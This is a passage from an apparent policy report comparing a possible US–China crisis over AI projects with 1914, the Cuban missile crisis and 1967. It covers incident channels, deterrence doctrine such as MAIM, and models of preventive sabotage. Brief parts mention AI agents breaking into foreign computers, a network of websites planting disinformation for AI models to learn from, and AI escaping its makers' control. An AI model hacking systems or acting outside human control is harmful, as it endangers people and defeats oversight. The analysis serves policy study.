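Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, gave VOA the example of an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as agents built on American models had recently done elsewhere. He said both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also have to assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to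 be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its proposed criteria on ten incidents. The criteria did not cover military uses, so they excluded Israel's reported use of AI to identify military targets. A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites, which had planted disinformation for AI models to learn from, did meet the criteria for escalation. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors uncovered the network without data from the AI systems, so company reports alone would miss some incidents that matter.

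Reporting duties matter because, once leaders have a direct channel, silence can look like evidence of an attack. Suppose a Chinese AI agent shuts down an American hospital, and Washington initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects Beijing to send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 30 per cent of attacks. If a warning comes, the probability of an accident rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If none comes, it falls to 12.5 per cent. Yet Beijing may have been silent only because the company had not told it about the incident. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a channel without domestic reporting could make an accident look more like an attack than it would with no channel at all.

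In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* was still proposing dedicated channels for Chinese developers to report incidents to their government.

A warning is also less convincing if an attacker would send the same one. In the example, if Beijing also sent the warning as a cover story after 90 per cent of attacks, it would leave Washington's estimate at 50 per cent. Technical staff could help by supplying details that the other side can check, such as which servers the agent used and how to block it. Some of those details would be commercially or militarily sensitive, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how both sides protect such information.

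Finally, a direct message helps only if someone answers it. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing may have been angry both times, or its officials may not have been allowed to speak until the leadership had decided what to say. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an AI channel would not require the two sides to trust each other first. Sun wants them to name contacts and agree on emergency procedures in advance. That would help when officials are slow or uncertain, but not when a government refuses to talk because it is angry.

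Another risk is that a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue, because it is part of the trade talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. In a standoff over AI projects, the military communications might be needed more than the incident channel, because a government considering sabotage would be worried about what its rival was building on purpose.

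## How later leaders used the comparison with 1914

The Cuban missile crisis, which led to the hotline, is the best-known case of a leader applying the history of 1914 to his own decisions. President John F. Kennedy had read Tuchman's *The Guns of August* earlier in 1962. On 16 October he learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers debated in secret for six days, then announced a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

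### What Kennedy took from Tuchman

*The Dramatist* (*Humanities*, 2012) describes how Tuchman covered the murder at Sarajevo and the ultimatums in one paragraph. She deliberately left out the Balkans and began her account of the crisis on 1 August, with general staffs "pounding the table" for the order to move. By then Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia, and Russia had ordered general mobilization. Starting so late makes the mobilization timetables look decisive, because governments had already made most of the choices historians now argue about.

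In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) recalled his brother discussing Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* on the evening of 23 October. The president talked about how the European powers had seemed to "tumble into war" through stupidity, misunderstandings and personal complexes. A few days later he said he would not follow a course that let anyone write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October". General Maxwell Taylor, his chief military adviser, wrote in a memoir quoted by Library of America that Kennedy also often cited Tuchman as evidence that generals tend to offer a single solution, which leaves politicians to choose between an inflexible war plan and doing nothing.

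*Thirteen Days* is a poor record of the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy wrote it in 1967 and never had the chance to revise it. He dates the "Missiles of October" remark to Saturday 26 October, but that day was a Friday. More seriously, the president secretly recorded many of the meetings, and History News Network calls the memoir's account of them largely fictional. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy was a leading hawk, and on 27 October he led the resistance to trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba.

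The tapes can't confirm or refute a private conversation between brothers. Taylor's memoir supports the claim that Kennedy talked about the book. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, also remembered him often repeating a story in which one German chancellor asked another how the war had happened and was told, "Ah, if only one knew." But Sorensen prepared *Thirteen Days* for publication, so he is not an entirely independent witness. A letter from before the crisis is better evidence. According to History News Network's *The Book That Stopped an Outbreak of Nuclear War*, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in July 1962 that "failure of communication, misunderstanding and mutual irritation" had often helped to bring on past wars.

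### Whether the book changed his choices

Several of Kennedy's decisions fit what he said about 1914. Against the advice of many advisers, he let a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, go through to Cuba. For the first boarding he picked the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter, which let the navy enforce the blockade without stopping a Soviet ship. He had agreed that if Cuban defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane, aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible, but only with his permission. When a U-2 was lost on 27 October, he did not authorize the strike, and so avoided the kind of automatic response that Tuchman had blamed for the war of 1914.

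But Kennedy had worried about misjudgment before Tuchman's book came out. In his July 1961 speech, *Report on the Berlin Crisis*, Kennedy (1961) blamed all three major wars of his lifetime on "serious misjudgments" about the intentions of others. His choice of a blockade over an air strike also has other explanations. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and he thought a surprise attack would ruin America's moral standing. His advisers also compared the situation with Pearl Harbor, Suez and the Soviet invasion of Hungary.

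Kennedy did not conclude from 1914 that military preparations were too dangerous to make. On 23 October, hours before the conversation about Tuchman, he told his advisers that if an invasion became inevitable he did not want to "waste any days having to get ready". A Russian general could have made the same argument in July 1914. Kennedy put bombers in the air and moved troops to Florida, but he kept the decision to use them for himself.

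The book probably gave Kennedy a vivid example of something he already believed. History News Network's headline goes too far in crediting it with stopping a nuclear war. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes the outcome as a dangerous draw that also owed something to last-minute compromise and good luck. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports the historian Sheldon Stern's conclusion that Kennedy's administration bore a substantial share of the blame for the crisis. Time also mattered, as Robert Kennedy thought the administration would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

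Historians have since rejected much of Tuchman's account, mainly because of evidence that some governments chose war or knowingly risked it. The Jewish Chronicle's *She helped JFK avoid nuclear war can Tuchman save us now* calls her "plain wrong" about the causes. Kennedy may have learned caution partly from a mistake. The lesson Taylor remembered still holds up fairly well. Moltke did tell the Kaiser that there was no alternative plan, though his own railway chief later said there was one, and a president's reasons for asking his generals for more options don't depend on who caused the First World War.

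The idea that nobody wanted war in 1914 is riskier to apply to a later crisis, because it encourages a leader to assume that his rival doesn't want war either. Kennedy assumed this about Khrushchev and seems to have been right, but a Russian minister who assumed it about Berlin in 1914 might have been wrong.

### How leaders choose their comparisons

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studies the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send troops to the South. He argues that a historical comparison helps a leader with six tasks. The table shows how the comparison with 1914 would help with each, next to its usual rival, the comparison with the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The entries are illustrations and do not come from Khong.

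| Task | 1914, as Tuchman told it | Munich, 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A quarrel that neither side wants to fight over | An aggressor testing his opponents |
| Judge the stakes | A general war | A bigger war later, on worse terms |
| Suggest a policy | Slow down and leave the rival a way out | Stand firm early |
| Predict whether it will work | Yes, because the rival also wants peace | Yes, because the aggressor is still weak |
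| Judge whether it is right | Both sides share the blame, so compromise is honourable | Giving way rewards aggression |
| Warn of dangers | Military plans that leave no choice | Concessions that invite new demands |

The comparison shapes how leaders see a rival before they have looked at the evidence about it. Khong found that officials tended to choose comparisons based on surface similarities. Korea and Vietnam were both divided Asian countries with a communist north, so Johnson's advisers thought of Vietnam as another Korea. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and that North Korea had openly invaded it. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues heard his objections but continued to compare Vietnam to Korea.

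Khong argues that comparisons with past wars helped shape leaders' decisions and weren't just a way to sell policies they had already chosen. His evidence is that officials also used the comparisons in private, and that the comparison with Korea explains details of what they chose. They bombed gradually and did not invade North Vietnam because China had entered the Korean War when American troops came near its border. This is persuasive for 1965, though one set of decisions can't show how often comparisons matter.

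Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they recommended that before using a comparison, a leader separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then list the similarities and differences between the two cases.

For Kennedy's use of 1914, the likenesses would include two armed alliances, generals pressing for an attack and preparations that might look like the start of one. The differences are at least as important:

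- German leaders in 1914 thought they might win a great war, while Kennedy and Khrushchev both expected a nuclear war to be a catastrophe.
- For Germany, mobilizing meant attacking. American forces could stay on alert for weeks without attacking anyone.
- In 1914 Vienna could start a war that Berlin then had to join. In 1962 Washington and Moscow could settle the matter over the head of Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro.

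US officials knew that the Soviets were building missile sites. They were less sure whether nuclear warheads had arrived, and they could only presume that Khrushchev would step back if he had time. Most of the differences between the two crises made war less likely in 1962 than in 1914. Listing these points would have supported Kennedy's hope of a settlement, but it would also have given him reason to doubt that the caution that succeeded in 1962 would work in a crisis more like 1914.

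### Nuclear alerts, Asia and Ukraine

In the early 1980s American strategists revived the comparison to think about nuclear alerts. Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the superpowers' warning systems had become so closely linked that each side would detect the other's alert and raise its own in response, much as the armies of 1914 had mobilized in response to one another. The next year *International Security* devoted an issue to the First World War and the nuclear age, which included the articles by Van Evera and Snyder on the offensive.

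Bracken feared what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union both went on full alert at once. The October 1973 war gives some evidence against this fear. When the United States raised the readiness of its nuclear forces near the end of the war, the Soviet Union did not respond with a comparable alert. That is reassuring about a case where one side held back, but it is little evidence of what would happen if both went on full alert.

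Later politicians mostly used 1914 as a general warning. At Davos in January 2014, the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, compared relations between China and Japan with those between Britain and Germany, which went to war in 1914 despite strong trade. Japanese officials later said that his interpreter had added to what he said. China's foreign ministry replied that he should reflect on Japan's own past wars. Such a comparison is unlikely to reassure the country placed in Germany's position.

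Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, borrowed Tuchman's title for a *Foreign Affairs* article of August 2020, "Beware the Guns of August—in Asia". He thought nationalist politics in Washington and Beijing had made an armed clash possible, most likely over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

European politicians took a new image for the same warning from Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the former West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt told the newspaper *Bild* that Europeans, Americans and Russians were behaving like the sleepwalkers in Clark's book. When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, who was wary of sending heavy weapons, reportedly told colleagues that he was no Kaiser Wilhelm. Clark resisted the comparison because in 2022 a single government had plainly broken the peace.

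### The rival lesson of Munich

Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, said there was "a whiff of Munich in the air" about the diplomacy with Moscow. European politicians therefore drew opposite conclusions about the same Russian army, depending on whether they compared the crisis with the approach to the First World War or the Second.

Robert Jervis explained the disagreement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, for which 1914 is the usual example, each side arms out of fear and frightens the other, so firmness makes matters worse. In the deterrence model, which people associate with 1938, the rival wants to expand and takes every concession as a sign of weakness. A leader who misreads the rival can therefore cause a war through either firmness or concession.

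Let m be the chance that the rival is the expanding kind. Let H be the harm done by conceding to such a rival, and K the harm done by threatening a rival who is only frightened. Firmness is then the better choice when

m > K / (H + K)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If threatening a frightened rival would do nine times as much harm as the other mistake, perhaps because it could start a nuclear war, the threshold is 0.9. To estimate m today, a leader needs evidence about this particular rival, which neither 1914 nor 1938 provides.

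The model allows only concession or firmness, but Kennedy combined them. He had grown up with the lesson of Munich and had written a book on Britain's slowness to rearm. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. In his speech announcing the blockade, Kennedy said the 1930s had taught "a clear lesson" about leaving aggression unchecked. The next evening he was talking about Tuchman. He seems to have used Munich to decide that the missiles had to go and 1914 to decide how hard to push. He also agreed to remove the missiles in Turkey, but hid this from the public, partly because it would have looked like appeasement.

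### Comparisons with AI

Few people seem to have applied the comparison with 1914 to AI in print, and those who have did so loosely. In May 2023 Henry Kissinger told *The Economist* that the United States and China were in a "classic pre-World War One situation", and that the speed of AI left them perhaps five to ten years to learn to live together. He was describing their relationship as a whole and did not explain how a crisis over AI would resemble July 1914.

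David Roberts, who claims no expertise in AI, makes a more detailed comparison in an undated Substack essay, where he likens mobilization to a computer program. He argues that the generals wrote the timetables but lost control of them once the trains started, and that people could lose control of an advanced AI in the same way. His comparison is about AI escaping its makers, not one state attacking another's project. It also depends on the weakest part of the older history, the claim that mobilization could not be stopped, since the Tsar did stop a general mobilization for almost a day.

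In 2026 two prominent commentators compared the AI race with nuclear weapons rather than with 1914. One of them, Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, wants someone to do for AI what Kissinger's 1957 book did for nuclear strategy, and thinks the world needs the kind of doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War. Ferguson has written a well-known history of the First World War, so he did not leave out 1914 because he was unfamiliar with it.

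In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, published that September, Andreas Kluth considers several games that Cold War strategists used. He thinks the AI race resembles Chicken more than a stable standoff. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Kluth worries about accident and miscalculation, much as Kennedy did after reading Tuchman, but he doesn't mention 1914. He wants the United States and China to slow down together and each verify that the other is doing so.

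Khong's research suggests that nuclear weapons come to mind first partly because they resemble AI on the surface. Like AI, they were a frightening new technology that scientists built and two great powers competed over, whereas people associate 1914 with horses and railways. The nuclear comparison may still suit Ferguson and Kluth's main question of how rival powers can live with a dangerous technology once both have it. The crisis of 1914 bears more directly on whether a government would attack before its rival acquired the technology.

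## The case that a standoff over AI projects would resemble these crises

The best-known argument that a state would attack a rival's AI project before it was finished comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a rival about to build superintelligence might lose control of it, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and be able to dominate every other state. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes the paper's conclusion that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

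On this argument, a government has reason to fear a rival's AI project whether it succeeds or fails. German generals in 1914 had reason to fear only the success of Russia's army programme, since its failure would have benefited Germany.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threatened state to use sabotage. The mildest method they describe is covert interference, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. The victim might blame its own engineers. A state could also physically damage the rival's AI infrastructure or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

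"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which no state would bid for AI dominance because it would know that its rivals would wreck the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not any government has adopted it as a policy. It recommends combining MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen a state's own economy and army.

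*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the research institute IAPS, reduces the argument to three claims: that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), that China will therefore sabotage the American project or threaten to, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

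Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The United States then backs down about 51 per cent of the time, but about 13 per cent of the time China acts and the United States does not back down. German leaders took a similar gamble in July 1914, when they hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. A crisis like 1914 requires only that China is afraid and willing to act on that fear, while MAIM keeps the peace only if the United States also backs down.

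### Why the case for racing gives a rival reason to attack

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to reach superintelligence first. He argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads will have a decisive military advantage, and that only a healthy lead for the democracies would leave a margin for error. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI.

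Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind this argument and try to show that they make racing very dangerous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would do. If so, China and Russia understand this too and would see an American project as a threat to their existence. The clearest reason is that superintelligence might let the United States disable their nuclear weapons before they could retaliate.

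Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival doesn't realize how important superintelligence is. This contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- The United States hides the project. They think this is probably impossible at the scale required.
- The rival believes it can win the race itself. But then the race is close, and the United States can't count on winning.

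Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack the United States despite its nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. The attacker would only have to destroy enough data centres and chip factories to remove the American lead. Neither side would want a nuclear war, so the attacker could reasonably doubt that the United States would start one. A government that expected to lose its independence anyway might prefer the risk of nuclear war to waiting. Moltke reasoned in much the same way about Russia in 1914. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack preemptive, but it is preventive by the definitions used for the earlier crises.

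Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each state likes mutual restraint best and races only if it thinks the other will. Schelling's game of surprise attack has the same structure. If the AI race does too, inspections could stop it. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* instead models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Schelling's game, mutual restraint is worth 1 and attacking alone is worth 0.5. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if attacking alone is worth more than 1. A government that only wants to be safe would probably not value sole possession of superintelligence more than mutual restraint, but one that wants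 to dominate might. The choice between the two models therefore depends partly on what governments want, and historians still dispute what Germany wanted in 1914.

### When leaders would be most tempted

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would make a preventive attack more likely. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. RAND published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*.

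The danger depends partly on the shift in power that leaders expect. A large, fast and lasting shift is the most dangerous. The shift that German leaders feared in 1914 was large but slower. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that falls behind may think it has time to catch up.

A state considering an attack would also be unsure how well it would work. A strike on a data centre could come too late if the rival had already copied the finished model to other machines, just as an Egyptian raid on Dimona in late May 1967 might have come after Israel had its first crude nuclear devices.

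Whether a state attacks also depends on the risk of retaliation and of losing allies' support. In 1973, the risk of losing that support was enough to stop Israel from striking first.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, as many did in 1914. RAND also counts the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger, even if it never goes to war.

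These variables fit the threshold for preventive war from the discussion of 1914. Let P be the value to a government of a future in which its rival builds powerful AI first but leaves it alone. Let L be the value of a future at the rival's mercy, W the value of sabotaging the project now, and q the chance that the rival will use its AI to dominate. Sabotage pays when

q > (P − W) / (P − L)

The expected shift in power determines L, while the effectiveness and cost of sabotage determine W. Leaders who think conflict is inevitable have a high q.

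To illustrate with invented values, suppose P is 100, covert sabotage is worth 80 because it may go undetected, and an open strike on data centres is worth 30 because it could start a war.

| What leaders expect if the rival dominates | L | Covert sabotage pays if q exceeds | An open strike pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker bargaining position | 40 | 0.33 | never pays |
| Loss of independence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
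| A threat to survival | −100 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

A government that puts q at 0.3 would leave the project alone if it feared only a weaker bargaining position, but would try covert sabotage if it feared for its independence or survival. It would always prefer covert sabotage to an open strike, so the last column matters only when covert methods have failed or aren't available.

RAND recommends building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres so that an attack would achieve less. If this lowered the value of covert sabotage from 80 to 60, the threshold in the middle row would double to 0.4.

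The table also shows how much the risk of attack depends on leaders' beliefs. RAND finds that the odds are highest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. In that case, if they thought they could avoid a general war, "they might roll the iron dice", an expression Bethmann also used in August 1914. Clark points out that telling leaders how powerful AI might become could therefore make them more willing to attack, though few people would want to keep them ignorant. Leaders could act on these beliefs even if they were wrong, just as European generals acted on a mistaken belief in the strength of the offensive.

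Not knowing what AGI would do might make the pressure on leaders to act especially strong, or it might discourage them from taking a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unclear, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a notice of another study.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND reports that Burdette and three colleagues also list preventive war among six ways AI could cause the next big war, in an article explaining why AI probably won't cause one. One of the colleagues, Karl Mueller, led the 2006 study of preemptive and preventive attack.

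Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That would make the leader the more likely attacker, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, worry mainly about a trailing state attacking the leader. A state that already had AGI might be more tempted to attack, perhaps because it would know what the technology could do and would have better tools for sabotage. It would more closely resemble Germany in 1914, which feared being overtaken. Egypt's interest in Dimona in 1967 is closer to a state trying to prevent a monopoly.

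### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, takes the risk of a preventive war seriously but thinks threats of sabotage would increase it. He and two colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia. He argues that the nuclear peace of the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after being struck, so neither had to strike first, whereas MAIM makes a first strike the normal response to danger.

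His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. The proposal has four parts.

The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which would lower each side's estimate of the chance that the other will strike. They could also cooperate on risks that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

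The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, partly to detect misuse and systems that escape human control. It would keep investing in AI to avoid ever falling decisively behind. A government that expects to keep up has less reason to fear the future, which raises L in the preventive model.

The most important part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending data centres, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing to keep essential services running during an attack. Resilience raises S in Schelling's model, the value of being struck first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it down.

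The older crises suggest that Mazarr's combination of promises and resilience is better than promises alone. A promise helps only with a rival that is afraid, which is why Meir's did not stop Sadat in 1973. Resilience would also help against a rival looking for an opportunity, though not necessarily against a desperate one.

### The crises and their counterparts

The comparisons in these arguments are mostly between AI and nuclear weapons. The pairings in the table below are this report's own. The last column gives a claim from the arguments that supports each pairing, if there is one. One of these claims comes from an OpenAI paper on how AI could affect international security. The paper lists the resources a state depends on and how quickly advantages erode among the most important features of AI.

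| In the crises | In a standoff over AI projects | Supporting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilization | A surge of computing power, sudden secrecy or a state takeover of laboratories | A project of the necessary size would be hard to hide (Katzke and Futerman) |
| The cost of a day's delay | A lead that leaders expect to compound | Attack is likeliest if leaders expect explosive growth and a lasting advantage (*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*) |
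| Reservists' absence from work | The cost of a prolonged pause | None |
| Allies' reactions | Dependence on a patron's chips or models | Dependence on resources determines who can keep up (OpenAI) |
| Sadat's position in 1973 | A trailing state that finds the status quo intolerable | A limited attack may look better than letting the rival finish (Katzke and Futerman) |

A rapid buildup of computing power would be as ambiguous as mobilization was in 1914. A state that suddenly builds many data centres might be serving ordinary customers, catching up with a rival or making a final push for superintelligence. If its laboratories stopped publishing or the army took them over, the last and most alarming explanation would become more believable, though a government might do both just to keep out spies.

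The resemblance is strongest if superintelligence brings a sudden leap in power, as Katzke and Futerman assume. One side might then have no time to respond between the other's successful training run and its own defeat. Germany's war plan left its neighbours almost as little time in 1914.

Even defensive preparations could bring on a crisis. Hardened and dispersed data centres would be safer once finished, but a rival watching the construction would see its chance to strike disappearing. Dayan saw Egypt's fortifications in the Sinai this way in 1967.

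Delay would look more damaging than it did to Joffre, who thought France would lose a fixed amount of territory for each day it waited. An AI lead might grow faster the longer it lasted, because the leader could use its better AI to speed up its research. Suppose two states start level, but one doubles the capability of its AI every three months and the other every four. After a year the leader's AI is twice as capable as its rival's, and after two years four times as capable. These figures are invented, but a government that expected something similar would find it hard to wait six months for talks.

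The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* warns that fear of losing could push a state to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival deploys one. The article calls this preemption, though it means racing to deploy rather than striking first.

Political leaders would also have trouble checking how urgent the situation was. They would depend on the people building the AI to tell them how quickly a lead would compound, and those people might want more money or fewer restrictions. The Kaiser had the same difficulty in 1914, when he depended on Moltke to tell him what the railway plan allowed.

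A pause in AI development could be costly, as Israel's call-up was in 1967. Expensive chips would stand idle, researchers might leave, and companies would lose income from products they could not release. If only one side paused, it would also fall behind. In the illustration above, a pause that reduces the value of waiting by 10 lowers the threshold for covert sabotage in the middle row from 0.2 to 0.1. The state that depended less on advanced AI could wait longer, much as Egypt could have outlasted Israel over a summer. A pause meant to allow time for diplomacy could therefore put one government under more pressure to act.

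A state that runs its army or economy on another country's chips or AI models would have to consider what its supplier might do. A government might hold back from sabotaging a rival if it would lose access to American models, as Meir held back in 1973 to keep receiving American weapons. But neither the United States nor China has a patron that could restrain it this way. Dependence would matter more for middle-sized states, or if an attack on chip factories hit a third country whose products the attacker needed. A supplier could also make matters worse by promising an ally full support and protection from retaliation. The ally might then take risks it would otherwise avoid, as Austria-Hungary did with Germany's blank cheque.

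Sadat's limited war suggests another reason for sabotage. A state far behind in AI might damage a few data centres to force negotiations, even if it did not believe that sabotage would let it catch up. It would hope that other governments would stop the conflict and press the leader to share its technology or accept limits. Katzke and Futerman also describe a limited attack, but their attacker wants to remove the leader's advantage.

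Threatening harsher retaliation might not deter such a state if it expected permanent inferiority. In the model of Sadat's war, improving what the weaker side could expect from peace did more to deter it than making defeat worse. The leading state's statements about its plans matter too. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped that the democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An official in Moscow or Beijing who took this as American policy would have little reason to value a peace in which the United States won the race. Mazarr wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that other states don't expect it to subjugate them.

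## Where the comparison with AI projects breaks down

A standoff over AI projects would differ from the older crises in at least eight ways, some of which make war less likely and some more likely. Nuclear weapons make a great war less tempting than it was in 1914, for example, but an AI project is harder to observe than an army.

### A danger that is not imminent

In June 1967 Israel had some reason to fear an attack within days. A government worried about a rival's AI project would fear what the project might make possible in months or years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the likely response "preventive sabotage". Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also thinks preventive attack is the most relevant route from the AI race to war.

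Israel's raid on Iraq in 1981 may therefore be a closer case. On 7 June Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Begin, by then prime minister, feared that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, though no Iraqi attack was imminent. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously and the United States held back some aircraft deliveries for a few months, but no war followed.

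The raid may still have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that it led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. Others think Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb and that the raid gave Israel more time. An attack could similarly delay an AI project while convincing its owner to hide the next one.

The strike on Osirak is a poor guide to the risk of retaliation, because Iraq was busy fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, compares sabotaging AI projects to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and that comparison has the same problem.

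AI differs less in motive from the actual crises than from the textbook idea of preemption, since preventive motives mattered in both 1914 and 1967. A standoff over AI could also become preemptive. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a government that attacks its rival first because it expects the rival to attack its AI project.

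### No order to mobilize

In 1914 the German ambassador learned from red posters in St Petersburg that Russia was mobilizing. AI development may produce no such signal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that such a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. They answer that under most projections it would take months or years. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response,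 and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence because rivals may have had little reason to attack the grid in peacetime.

Even when progress is gradual, an attack can become worthwhile at a particular point. In the earlier example of a government that fears for its independence, covert sabotage is worthwhile once q, the chance that the rival will use its AI to dominate, is above 0.2. Suppose q is 0.1 and rises by 0.02 a month. Sabotage becomes worthwhile in the sixth month even if the rival does nothing new that month, so the rival would have no particular reason to expect trouble then.

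A clear red line might help less than the critics suppose. Israel had one in 1967, against closing the Straits of Tiran, and Nasser closed them anyway.

### What a rival can see

Arnold thinks governments would watch chips, computing power and data centres because these are the easiest to count. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer a bid for superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. The United States might also miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them.

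Trying to learn more about a rival's AI project could create further problems. A spy monitoring a project looks much like one stealing from it, and a government that fears sabotage has reason to spread false reports that its own project is behind.

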